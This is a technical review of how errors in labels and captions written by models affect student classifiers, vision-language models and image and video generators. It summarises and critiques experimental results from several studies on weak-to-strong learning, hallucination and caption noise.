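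Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for simple mathematical models that a student can win in three ways:

- It can correct for a labeller that has fitted its own training data too closely.
- Its built-in preferences among possible solutions can suit the task better than the labeller's.
- It can learn the easy features of a task from the labeller and supply the hard ones from its own earlier training.

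Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split the labeller's error into a part $I$ that the student can represent, and therefore inherits, and a part $F$ that it can't represent and filters out. For a simple linear student and squared error, this gives

$$\text{error of labeller}=I+F,\qquad \text{error of student}=A+I$$

where $A$ is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student beats its labeller exactly when $F$ is larger than $A$. In one of their examples, two sets of labellers have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Choosing the most accurate labeller can thus be a mistake. Large neural networks are not linear students, so the equations don't carry over exactly, though they agree with what Burns and colleagues found in their experiments.

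### Models that learn from their own guesses

A model can also label its own training data. In pseudo-labelling, developers train a classifier on a small set of correct labels, have it predict the labels of a much larger set, and continue training it on those predictions.

A classifier trained on its own guesses can reinforce its mistakes, a problem called confirmation bias. Suppose that it gives a photograph of a deer a 55% chance of being a horse. The photograph is then labelled "horse", and training on that label raises the probability to, say, 70%. In the next round, the classifier repeats the mistake more confidently and tends to label similar photographs of deer as horses too. After several rounds, a few correct labels for deer make little difference.

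*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. With 4,000 correct labels and pseudo-labels for the rest, a plain version of the method had an error rate of 11.4%. Training on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, which discourages extreme confidence, lowered the rate to 7.2%. With only 500 correct labels, the error rate was 32.1% even with blending. Only about one image in each batch of 100 then had a correct label, so the model was training almost entirely on its own labels. To address this, Arazo and colleagues put a minimum number of correctly labelled images in every batch.

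Self-reinforcement can sometimes help. Burns and colleagues rewarded students for being confident in their own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With their weakest labeller and strongest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It probably helped because the students, unlike a classifier that starts from 500 labelled images, had already learned a great deal before they received any labels, so their own guesses were often better than the labeller's.

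### Small classifiers trained on language models' labels

The most common practical case is a small text classifier trained on a large language model's labels. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025) tested such classifiers on four tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, product categories in online shops, political positions in party manifestos, and hate speech on Twitter. Two versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, labelled the training texts after receiving three examples of the task. Lu and Smith then trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model of the BERT type, five times on each set of labels and compared the results with those from training on the original, correct labels.

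| Task | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, 3B labels | Accuracy, 7B labels | Same answer in all five runs, correct labels | Same answer, 3B labels | Same answer, 7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.84% | 93.33% | 92.95% | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Product categories | 96.26% | 66.05% | 92.74% | 95% | 70% | 69% |
| Manifestos | 83.56% | 66.02% | 71.51% | 82% | 50% | 30% |
| Hate speech | 91.13% | 86.86% | 83.89% | 89% | 47% | 77% |

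On film reviews, the labeller's mistakes did almost no harm to the student. On product categories, using the smaller labeller lowered the student's score by 30 points. With the larger labeller, the student did much better on product categories but slightly worse on hate speech. Lu and Smith examined the errors by hand and found that both labeller and student did badly on rare categories, which suggests that the student had learned the labeller's weaknesses.

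Students trained on model labels also stopped improving earlier as the training set grew. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the student's error in two:

$$\text{error}\approx \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_S)+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_S\,\|\,\hat P)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the true probabilities of the labels, $P_S$ is those in the labeller's output and $\hat P$ is those the student has learned. KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. More data reduces the second term but leaves the first unchanged. This is correct for probabilities, but it doesn't by itself explain a plateau in accuracy, because random flips also make the first term positive and a student trained on them can still reach 100% accuracy. The explanation holds only if many of the labeller's mistakes are systematic.

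The instability is harder to interpret. With the 7B labels, students sorted products with an average accuracy of 92.74%, yet only 69% of texts received the same answer in all five runs. If both figures are right, at most about 1% of texts can have received the same wrong answer every time. Most of the mistakes must then have changed from run to run, which isn't what one would expect from a student that copies a fixed pattern. It is also odd that the five students trained on 3B labels for the manifestos reportedly all had the same accuracy, even though they gave differing answers on half the texts. The falls in accuracy are therefore better evidence than the figures on stability.

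The labellers in this study were small even for 2025, but much larger ones also pass on mistakes. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, used models with 120 and 235 billion parameters to mark the names of people, places, diseases and so on in four collections of text. On each collection, the student's F1 score was within about three points of the labeller's and well below what it achieved with correct labels. On OntoNotes, the labeller scored 66.2, the student 65.5, and a student trained on correct labels 82.0. When the researchers excluded the wrong labels from training, which they could do only because they had the correct ones for comparison, the scores came close to those with correct labels, so the wrong labels caused most of the loss.

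Merdjanovska and colleagues also checked how many of the student's mistakes were in places where the labeller had gone wrong too:

| Student's mistake | Labeller also wrong there |
|---|---|
| Wrong start or end of a name | 81% |
| Missed name | 79% |
| Marked something that isn't a name | 63% |
| Wrong type of name | 55% |

Not all of this overlap is copying, because two models can independently make the same mistake on a difficult passage. But the differences between the rows are informative. For instance, a labeller that regularly leaves out titles such as "Dr" is applying a simple rule, which is easy for a student to learn.

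### A student that did as well with model labels

In other cases, student models have done about as well with model labels as with human ones. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abuse detection, highlights a study of media bias in which classifiers trained on 48,330 model-labelled sentences matched those trained on human labels and outperformed the models that had labelled the sentences. The original study, *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling* (Horych, Mandl and colleagues, 2025), largely supports this summary but adds important qualifications.

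The task was to decide whether a sentence from a news article contains loaded wording. Three open models, Zephyr 7B, OpenChat 3.5 and Llama 2 13B Chat, each labelled every sentence, and the majority decided. The researchers balanced the dataset across the political spectrum, trained RoBERTa on 70% of it, and tested the trained model on BABE and BASIL, two datasets labelled by human experts. The scores below are Matthews correlations, which are 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels no better than chance.

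| Source of the predictions | BABE | BASIL |
|---|---|---|
| Best single labeller | 0.614 | not tested |
| Majority vote of the three labellers | 0.639 | not tested |
| Student trained on 34,000 majority-vote labels | 0.662 | 0.205 |
| Student trained on 3,000 majority-vote labels | 0.638 | 0.201 |
| Student trained on 3,000 human labels | 0.678 | 0.174 |

The student trained on the larger set of model labels outperformed all the models that labelled its data, and it came close to the student trained on human labels on BABE. The human labels had an advantage there because they came from BABE's own training set. On BASIL, which was new to both students, the student trained on model labels did better, but both scored poorly. The model-labelled set was also more than ten times as large, and with 3,000 labels each, the human labels gave clearly better results on BABE. Horych and colleagues trained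 each student only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Voting removes mistakes that the labellers don't share. If three labellers are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. The vote improved only slightly on the best single labeller here, as expected if the three shared many of their mistakes.

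One such shared tendency may be to flag too much. Kath and colleagues cite research in which Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 consistently labelled too many messages as abusive, apparently because their safety training had made them cautious, whereas Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too few. In the media bias study, the student trained on model labels found more of the biased sentences in BABE than the student trained on human labels (81% against 77%), but more of the sentences it flagged were neutral (12.5% against 8.4%). Irrelevant changes also altered its answers more often. When the researchers replaced the name of one minority or religious figure with another, it kept its answer 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the student trained on human labels.

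## Does training on hallucinated captions make vision-language models hallucinate?

Training on hallucinated captions and answers makes vision-language models less accurate, and it probably makes them hallucinate more. But the harm can be negligible when few of the answers are wrong, and researchers have undone most of the harm even when at least half were wrong. A vision-language model has usually learned a lot about images before developers fine-tune it on a labeller's output, so the effect of a false caption depends partly on that earlier training.

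To test this, some researchers removed hallucinations from an existing dataset and trained on the cleaned version, while others added errors to a mostly correct dataset.

### Cleaning the LLaVA data

An early study of the first kind, *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023), used the 158,000 LLaVA samples, which GPT-4 wrote without receiving the images. It extended the CHAIR metric from objects to relations and attributes, and found that 28.1% of sentences mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, 36.0% gave a wrong relation between objects, and 33.7% gave an object a wrong attribute, such as its colour or size.

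The headline figure of 32.6% hallucinated data is the average of these three rates. The share of sentences with at least one error is at least 36.0%, and could be much higher if the three kinds of error mostly occur in different sentences. But models did much of the checking. An object detector listed what was in each image, and the captioning model BLIP judged whether the relations and attributes matched, so some of the "hallucinations" may be mistakes by these two models.

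To clean the data, Yu and colleagues built a system that cross-checks each description:

1. A parser breaks the description into small statements, such as "man next to river".
2. ChatGPT writes a question for each statement, in this case about how close the man is to the river.
3. Three vision-language models (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) answer the question from the image.
4. A further model scores how well each answer agrees with the statement, and the system averages the three scores.
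5. If the average is below 0.5, ChatGPT deletes the statement and tidies up the sentence.

The idea is that different models tend to give different answers about something that isn't there. For example, the system deleted a mention of a bird "perched near the top of the scene" from a description of a girl reading in a purple room. Cleaning lowered the three error rates to 8.3%, 20.7% and 17.1%, and shortened the descriptions by about 9%.

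Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned two student models, MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, on the original and the cleaned data, and had them write descriptions of similar length for 500 new images. They also made a third version of the data, adding images in which they had pasted often-hallucinated objects into scenes where those objects are rare, to try to weaken associations like the one between roads and cars.

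| Student | Training data | Sentences with an absent object | Sentences with a wrong relation | Sentences with a wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Original | 35.0% | 34.8% | 26.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Cleaned | 19.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Cleaned, plus extra images | 16.6% | 17.1% | 20.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Original | 32.6% | 32.0% | 29.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Cleaned | 22.2% | 21.1% | 24.2% |
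| mPLUG-Owl | Cleaned, plus extra images | 19.3% | 17.6% | 16.5% |

The study reports a 44.6% relative reduction in hallucinations for MiniGPT-4, which includes the effect of the extra images. This figure averages the three measures in the table with three similar ones that count individual errors instead of sentences. Cleaning alone reduced the same average by about 37% for MiniGPT-4 and 28% for mPLUG-Owl, which are still large effects from changing only the training data.

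It is less clear how much of the improvement came from removing false statements in particular. Yu and colleagues also tried stricter thresholds than the 0.5 they chose. At 0.9, the system deleted almost everything, true or false, and the student's average hallucination rate was 13.6%, practically the same as the 13.8% at 0.5. A student can therefore hallucinate less simply because its training descriptions contain less. The student's score on MME, a test of yes/no questions about images, supports the choice of 0.5. It rose from 1,149 with the original data to 1,207 at 0.5, but fell to 739 at 0.9.

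Using models as checkers adds to the uncertainty. The three checkers share visual components, so they may miss the same errors. MiniGPT-4 was both a checker and a student. BLIP-2 also helped label the test images, alongside existing human annotations, so a student trained on statements BLIP-2 accepted may have had an advantage in the scoring.

In a small human check of 200 instructions, the cleaned data scored 451 points for accuracy against 371 for the original, with almost no difference in quality. The cleaning removed real errors, but nobody measured how many it missed or how many true statements it deleted.

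### Captions with half their words replaced

Putting errors into good data gives researchers more control, because they know which captions they changed. Kaplan, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Data Corruption on Multimodal Long Form Responses*, started with 213,000 detailed captions, which they treated as correct. They hid each word with a probability of one half and asked Gemini, a Google model, to fill the gaps with suitable words, without giving it any information about the image.

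In one example, a blonde woman in a black headband sits in a wheat field with a laptop on her lap and a hand on the keyboard. After the procedure, the caption describes her with a white headband, a book in her lap and her feet on a keyboard, while a screen still lights up her face. The laptop probably became a book because people often have a book in their lap. These errors therefore resemble those of a labeller that never receives the image, although there are far more of them than in most real captions.

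Kaplan and colleagues first trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on 1.23 million samples from other datasets. They then fine-tuned copies of it on the detailed captions, altering a different number of captions for each copy. Altering only a small portion of the captions significantly impaired long descriptions but left short question answering and multiple choice relatively intact. In one published example, the model trained on altered captions gives a contradictory description of a cat "looking at the camera with its eyes closed".

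There are two plausible reasons for this difference. One is that length itself makes answers more vulnerable to hallucination. According to *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), large vision-language models rely heavily on their own earlier text when they write freely, so a first mistake can lead to more. A one-word answer has no earlier text that could mislead the model.

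The other reason is that the experiment altered only the long captions. The other 1.23 million samples, which included training data for four of the five short-answer tests, were unchanged, and the model may have kept what it learned from them. Separating the two explanations would require putting errors into the short answers too.

It is also unclear how many false statements the altered captions contained. Many of the hidden words were ones like "the", and Gemini could often guess the original or find a harmless substitute. *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data* (2024) used a similar method but hid only phrases that referred to something in the image. The replacements were meant to be false, but only 66% of them were real hallucinations.

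### Deliberately wrong answers

In *Corrupted but Not Broken*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025) put errors into short answers, multiple-choice answers and conversations. They took 100,000 samples from the training data of LLaVA-1.5 and had GPT-4o replace correct answers with wrong ones, which had to look plausible to someone who couldn't see the image. For example, three giraffes became two, a lobster sandwich became a turkey sandwich, and "no" became "yes".

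They then fine-tuned a vision-language model built on Llama 3.1 8B and averaged its scores on 11 tests:

| Fine-tuning data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100,000 correct samples | 61.7 |
| 40,000 correct samples | 59.3 |
| 40,000 correct and 60,000 wrong samples | 39.1 |

Leaving out 60,000 samples lowered the model's score by 2.4 points, while including them with wrong answers lowered it by 22.6. Most of the 22.6-point drop therefore came from learning wrong answers rather than from having fewer correct ones.

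A loss of this kind is to be expected when most of the answers are wrong. But a model that reliably gives the wrong answer to a yes/no question must be able to work out the right one, so it may still be able to interpret pictures.

Gou and colleagues kept the answers correct for one type of task and put errors into the others. The three types were short answers, multiple choice and conversation, which tested much the same visual knowledge and differed mainly in the form of the answer, such as a single word or the letter of an option. The errors did little harm to performance on the type with correct answers. For instance, when the short answers were correct, the model did about as well on short-answer tests as one trained entirely on correct data, even though 60% of its training set was wrong.

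This suggests that the model had learned to answer wrongly in a particular format. It also supports the second explanation for Kaplan and colleagues' result, that short answers stayed accurate because the training data for them was good.

### Switching off the wrong answers

If the damage is a habit, it may depend on a small part of the model. Gou and colleagues searched for that part by estimating how much each weight (one of the internal numbers that training adjusts) contributes to a given set of answers:

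$$I_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|\,\right]$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight, and $\ell$ is the loss, which is large when the model gives the answer a low probability. The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, so multiplying it by the weight gives an estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. The average is over 1,000 samples.

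They calculated these values once for wrong answers and once for correct ones. Then they set to zero the weights that were in the top 20% for the wrong answers but not in the top 22% for the correct ones. This disabled 1.39% of the weights and raised the average score from 39.1 to 57.1, close to the 59.3 of the model trained only on the 40,000 correct samples.

Setting weights to zero can't teach a model anything new about giraffes, so the model must still have had that knowledge. This is strong evidence that the damage was mostly reversible. The method is impractical as a repair, though, because it requires samples already known to be right or wrong and a second model trained on correct data. Gou and colleagues also kept increasing the two percentages until the score improved significantly, so the result may be somewhat inflated.

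Further training works too. After about 20,000 samples with correct answers, most of the damaged models had largely recovered.

### Letting the damaged model find the errors

Developers can only train further on correct samples if they know which samples are correct. A common method is to discard the samples with the highest perplexity, a measure that is high when a model assigns a text low probability. This works badly after training on wrong answers, because the model has learned to assign them high probability.

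Gou and colleagues instead showed the damaged model each image, question and answer from its training set and asked whether the answer was correct. They call this self-validation. The score is the perplexity of the reply "No", which for a single word is

$$\text{perplexity}=\frac{1}{P(\text{No})}$$

A high value means the model assigns a low probability to "No", so the answer is probably correct. Gou and colleagues kept the 30% of samples with the highest values and trained the model further on those.

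In this experiment, half of the training answers were wrong, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 49.1. Self-validation and further training raised it to 60.2. Choosing samples by ordinary perplexity raised it only to 54.7. Of eight other established methods, one raised it to 55.8, and the other seven helped little or made the score slightly worse.

Self-validation probably works because the training data contained no questions about whether an answer was correct. The model had learned to answer wrongly in certain formats, and the validation questions used a different one.

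Training on errors also made the model better at finding them. In one version of the experiment, where Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the errors, Gou and colleagues set the threshold so that half of the correct samples passed. Of all the samples that passed, 81.7% were correct with a model trained on errors, compared with 70.0% with a model trained only on correct answers. They attribute this to the model having learned what wrong answers look like. When they asked models for an incorrect answer, a model trained on data with even 10% errors was much more likely to produce the incorrect answers in the dataset.

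The method brought the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, only from 36.0 back up to 42.3, compared with 45.8 for correct data. Gou and colleagues didn't test models with more than 8 billion parameters.

### Are deliberate errors like real hallucinations?

GPT-4o's wrong answers were plausible, as hallucinations usually are, but they differ from a captioner's ordinary mistakes in several ways.

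First, there were many more of them. Real captions are mostly correct, and *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* (2024) notes that hallucinations typically affect only particular details. Lower error rates may do much less harm. When Gou and colleagues fine-tuned a newer model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on data with different shares of wrong answers, they obtained these average scores:

| Wrong answers | None | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
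|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 64.7 | 64.6 | 62.9 | 60.1 | 58.6 | 51.1 |

The average hardly changed when 10% of the answers were wrong. It fell steeply only when that share rose from 40% to 50%.

The second difference is that Gou and colleagues corrupted randomly chosen samples. A captioner's mistakes often recur with particular objects, and *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?* found that different captioners tend to make different kinds of mistakes. It traces some mistakes, such as a remark that envelopes in a picture are "likely for mailing purposes", to associations in text. The 10% result is not very reassuring if errors are concentrated on particular objects.

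The error rate alone is a poor guide to the damage, because the source of the errors also matters. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 55.8 when trained on correct data. With half the answers wrong, it scored 43.7 when GPT-4o had written the errors and 36.0 when Gemini 2.5 Flash had, although both models had received the same instructions.

Gou and colleagues also ran one experiment with natural errors. They trained a deliberately weak labeller on 20,000 correct samples, had it answer the questions in the full set, and took half of the student's training answers from it. The table compares the effect of its errors with that of GPT-4o's deliberate errors on the same student, built on Qwen2.5 7B.

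| Test | All answers correct | Half deliberately wrong | Half from the weak labeller | Weak labeller, after self-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 tests | 59.8 | 45.6 | 47.8 | 57.2 |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 84.8 | 26.3 | 72.2 | 85.0 |
| GQA (short answers about scenes) | 56.9 | 38.7 | 43.6 | 52.9 |
| MMBench (multiple choice) | 70.2 | 64.8 | 51.1 | 62.9 |
| LLaVA-Wild (long answers) | 65.0 | 55.2 | 33.4 | 61.0 |

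The averages are similar, but the two kinds of error do the most damage on different tasks. Deliberate errors lowered the POPE score far more than natural ones, which lowered it by about 13 points. A weak labeller presumably gets many yes/no questions right, whereas GPT-4o was told to get them wrong. On long answers, natural errors did three times as much damage as deliberate ones.

The researchers counted every answer from the weak labeller as corrupted, although some were correct. Each natural error may therefore do more harm than the averages suggest. The fall on long answers may not reflect hallucination alone, however. A language model grades that test for overall quality, so the student may also have lost points by copying a terse or clumsy style. Of the 11 tests, only POPE was designed specifically to measure hallucination.

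Self-validation also repaired most of the damage from natural errors. But this student was built on a competent language model and its labeller was weak by design, so the student could detect many of the labeller's mistakes. A student that resembles its labeller would be more likely to accept them. For example, if both associate desks with televisions, the student may well judge a caption correct when it mentions a television that isn't in the image.

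The most informative experiment would be to fine-tune two copies of a student model, one on a current captioner's output and the other on the same captions after people had corrected them, and then count the hallucinations in each model's descriptions. Yu and colleagues came closest to this, but they used data written without the images and had models make the corrections. There is good evidence that hallucinated training data causes hallucination, but we don't yet know how much harm the 6 or 7% of wrong sentences from a good recent captioner would do.

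### Reinforcement learning without the picture

All the student models so far learned by imitating answers. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model has to hallucinate during reinforcement learning.

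Researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on about 2,100 geometry problems with diagrams. In one version of the training set they replaced every diagram with a blank image, in another they used random images from the dataset, and in a third they removed the text of the problems. The models still had to answer, so they had to make up the missing information. The table shows their average scores on four visual mathematics tests, in which nothing was removed or replaced.

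| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.72 | 50.89 |
| Normal problems | 44.74 | 53.52 |
| Blank images | 42.25 | 53.15 |
| Random images | 42.45 | 54.23 |
| No problem text | 42.34 | 53.51 |

Every version improved both models. The smaller model gained about half as much from the spoiled problems as from the normal ones, while the larger model gained about the same from both. The larger model scored highest after training with random images, but the 0.7-point lead could easily be due to chance.

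The way the training assigns rewards explains much of this. For each problem, the model generates five attempts, and each attempt $i$ receives a reward $R_i$ that depends mainly on whether its final answer is correct. The training then compares the attempts with each other:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose one of five attempts is correct, and a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the correct attempt gets +2 and each of the others −0.5. If a model describes a triangle that isn't in the image and this leads to a wrong answer, training makes that attempt less likely. But if all five attempts are wrong, they get the same reward, so none has a higher $A_i$ than the others.

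With blank images instead of diagrams, the larger model solved only 9.7% of the geometry problems before training and 14.1% after. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the successful attempts contained sound reasoning from the text, and that training strengthened this reasoning more than it taught the model to use pictures. Results from one test support this explanation. Even with normal training, the larger model gained about 5 points on questions that gave most of the information in words, but less than 2 on those that gave most of it in the image.

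The models did use images when they had them. After normal training, replacing the test images with blank ones lowered the larger model's average score from 53.52 to 30.68.

These results are not evidence that hallucinated labels are harmless in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues corrupted the problems but left the answer key correct, and the correct key kept training from rewarding bad reasoning. If a labeller had written the key, then wherever it was wrong, training would have rewarded attempts that reached the same wrong answer and discouraged correct ones. They also tested the models only on mathematics and did not measure whether the models described images more or less truthfully afterwards.

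## What do wrong captions do to image and video generators?

A classifier can tolerate scattered mistakes in its labels because it only has to pick the most likely label. An image generator learns the range of images that go with a caption and produces one from that range for each prompt. If one in twenty pictures captioned "a cat" shows a dog, a generator that has learned its training set perfectly will produce a dog for one in twenty requests for "a cat".

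Suppose that a fraction $e$ of the captions belong to some other image, chosen at random. For a caption $c$, the generator then learns

$$\tilde p(x\mid c)=(1-e)\,p(x\mid c)+e\,p(x)$$

where $p(x\mid c)$ is the range of images that really fit the caption and $p(x)$ is the range of images in the whole dataset. More data of the same kind makes the generator's copy of this mixture more exact, but the wrong images stay in it.

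Most leading generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to an image, and the model has to predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes what it predicts, step by step. Training minimises the squared error

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2\,\right]$$

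where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$ and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction. The squared error is lowest when the model predicts an average over all the training images that could lie behind the noise, so every image with a wrong caption shifts the prediction a little.

### Moving letters with known errors

*Moving Alphabet* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured the effect of wrong captions using videos so simple that a caption can describe them exactly. Each two-second video shows one to three letters moving across an almost black background and bouncing off the edges. A program randomly picks seven attributes for each letter: which letter it is, its font, colour, size, rotation, direction and speed. It then writes a caption such as "A medium light green lowercase x in handwritten font, rotated 315 degrees", followed by the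 details of the movement.

The researchers lowered the precision of these captions by replacing attributes with random wrong values, and lowered their recall by leaving attributes out. For example, they replaced each attribute 5% of the time to get 95% precision, and left each one out 10% of the time to get 90% recall. Combining seven levels of precision with five levels of recall gave 35 sets of captions for the same 50,000 videos. They trained a separate 800-million-parameter model from scratch on each set, then had it generate videos from 6,000 new captions that were complete and correct.

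Because the program also knew what each new video should look like, they could compare the generated letters with the real ones pixel by pixel. The score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

Here MSE is the average squared difference in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, within the area of the letters. A score 10 dB higher means a tenth of the error, and a score 3 dB lower means about twice the error. No model in this study could exceed about 23 dB, because the models generate video in a compressed form that loses some detail. A video with a pure red letter entirely missing would score roughly 5 dB.

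| Training captions | Score in dB |
|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 12.3 |
| 1% of attributes wrong | 12.4 |
| 5% wrong | 6.6 |
| 50% wrong | 5.0 |
| 70% wrong | 4.3 |
| 50% left out | 5.4 |
| 70% left out | 4.8 |

Getting 1% of attributes wrong did no harm. As the error rate rose from 1% to 5%, the score fell from 12.4 to 6.6 dB, meaning the squared error almost quadrupled. Further errors made comparatively little difference.

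This fall is less surprising when we count captions instead of attributes. A caption for two letters states 14 attributes. If each is wrong 1% of the time, $0.99^{14}$ or 87% of such captions are entirely correct, but if each is wrong 5% of the time, only $0.95^{14}$ or 49% are. The score is also strict, since a letter with the right colour and shape in the wrong place counts as almost entirely wrong. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact position of the drop is uncertain.

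Colour accuracy fell from 95% with correct captions to 21% when half the attributes were wrong and 8% when 70% were, which is no better than guessing among the ten colours. A generator that merely reproduced the errors in its captions would have got the colour right 50% and 30% of the time, so these models did worse than that. Perhaps they learned to ignore colour words that carried so little information. Part of the fall may also come from the measurement. In videos with two or three letters, the researchers checked the colour where each letter should have been, so a misplaced letter could also count as having the wrong colour.

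Omissions did less damage to colour accuracy, which was 39% with half the attributes left out. Zheng and colleagues also compared pairs of models with the levels of precision and recall swapped, for example 90% precision and 50% recall against the reverse. On average, the model with higher precision did better on colour, size, direction and speed, although results for direction and speed were noisy. They recommend that developers on a limited budget check that captions are correct before making them more complete.

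Bad captions also slowed training. The researchers measured how much computation each model needed to reach a fixed error in predicting noise, using correct captions for the check. Models whose captions left out 70% of attributes needed at least twice as much as the model with perfect captions, and one, whose captions were also 70% wrong, never reached that error. With complete captions, wrong attributes raised the computation needed by up to 3.3 times. The model trained on complete captions with 70% of attributes wrong eventually reached the same error but still got most colours wrong, so models with equal prediction error were not equally good.

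### Details that no caption mentions

Captions of real videos always leave something out. To see how a generator handles an attribute that captions never describe, Zheng and colleagues removed every mention of size, colour or direction from otherwise perfect captions. The program had chosen each size, colour and direction equally often, so an unbiased generator would do the same.

Direction stayed nearly balanced because the captions still gave the start and end positions, which are enough to infer it. The captions had no similar clues to size and colour, and the models came to favour some sizes and colours over others. Four models trained on the same captions from different random starting points each favoured different colours, so the colour preferences didn't come from the data.

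In a simpler version of the test that isolated a single attribute, the models' preferences for particular sizes were much stronger. The average divergence from the training data (KL, where 0 means identical proportions) was 0.44, compared with 0.03 for models trained without captions. Making 80% of letters one size and 10% each of the other two would give about 0.46. Omissions in captions can therefore introduce a bias that is in neither the videos nor the captions. The effect was much weaker for colour, with a divergence of 0.10 compared with 0.06 without captions.

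### Can a generator recover?

Users of diffusion models can strengthen the influence of the prompt through classifier-free guidance. The model makes one prediction with the caption and one without it, and the difference is multiplied by a guidance scale $s$:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)+s\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\bigr)$$

With $s=1$, this is the prediction with the caption, the setting for all the results above. Larger values of $s$ exaggerate whatever the caption changes, and the probability of an image becomes roughly proportional to $\tilde p(x\mid c)^s/p(x)^{s-1}$. In theory this should suppress random errors, because the wrong images are much the same for every caption. If ten colours are equally common and half the colour words are wrong, a generator that has learned the mixture exactly would produce the right colour 50% of the time with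 $s=1$ and about 90% with $s=2$.

In practice, guidance helped much less. For a model trained on captions with 70% precision and 70% recall, guidance raised size accuracy from 66% to 80%, but the pixel score only from 5.0 to 6.3 dB. When precision and recall were both 30%, colour accuracy stayed near chance at every guidance scale. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to guidance pushing the model towards the wrong colours. This explanation is doubtful for random errors, because no single wrong colour was nearly as common as the right one. More likely, the model had never learned to connect colour words with colours, so guidance had nothing to strengthen.

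They also fine-tuned the damaged models on 1,000 to 10,000 correctly captioned videos. The table shows how much of the lost pixel score this recovered. The first four figures are for 5,000 videos.

| Captions in the original training | Test videos | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of attributes wrong | One letter | 55% |
| 30% wrong | One letter | 43% |
| 30% wrong | Two letters | 21% |
| 30% wrong | Three letters | 11% |
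| 50% or more wrong | All | Almost none |
| 10% left out | All | All of it |
| 30% or more left out | All | Under 20% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that omissions are much easier to repair than errors, because a model trained on incomplete captions has nothing to unlearn. Their conclusion holds when 10% of attributes are affected, but at 30% the difference mostly disappears.

The damage was harder to repair than in the vision-language models of Gou and colleagues, most of which largely recovered with further training on correct samples. Those models could already interpret pictures before being fine-tuned on wrong answers, so the correct samples only had to restore that ability. The letter generators started from scratch, apart from ready-made components for reading text and compressing video. A model trained only on half-wrong captions had not previously learned what "blue" looks like.

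This is a plausible explanation, but the two experiments also differ in task and scoring, and matching a video pixel by pixel is much harder than picking the right option in a multiple-choice test. A better test would train a letter generator on correct captions first, fine-tune it on wrong ones, and then try to repair it. *Moving Alphabet* also goes too far in calling the damage permanent. Ten thousand correct captions were not enough to undo the effect of 50,000 wrong ones, but a larger number might be.

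### Is there a similar drop with photographs?

An older experiment on photographs found no such sudden fall. In *Precision or Recall?*, Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024) fine-tuned an image generator, PixArt-α, on about 8,000 photographs with human-written captions. They varied recall by adding as many as three descriptions of regions of the photograph, and precision by having a language model, Llama 2, alter a share of the sentences. Each score below is the average of five tests of whether generated images have the right colours, shapes, textures, positions and relationships.

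| Unaltered sentences | Main caption only | With three regions described |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.320 | 0.347 |
| 75% | 0.299 | 0.336 |
| 50% | 0.283 | 0.324 |
| 25% | 0.257 | 0.314 |
| 0% | 0.238 | 0.300 |

The scores fell gradually, by similar amounts at each step. Precision again mattered more than recall. A generator trained on only the correct main captions was better than one trained on altered captions with three times as much text.

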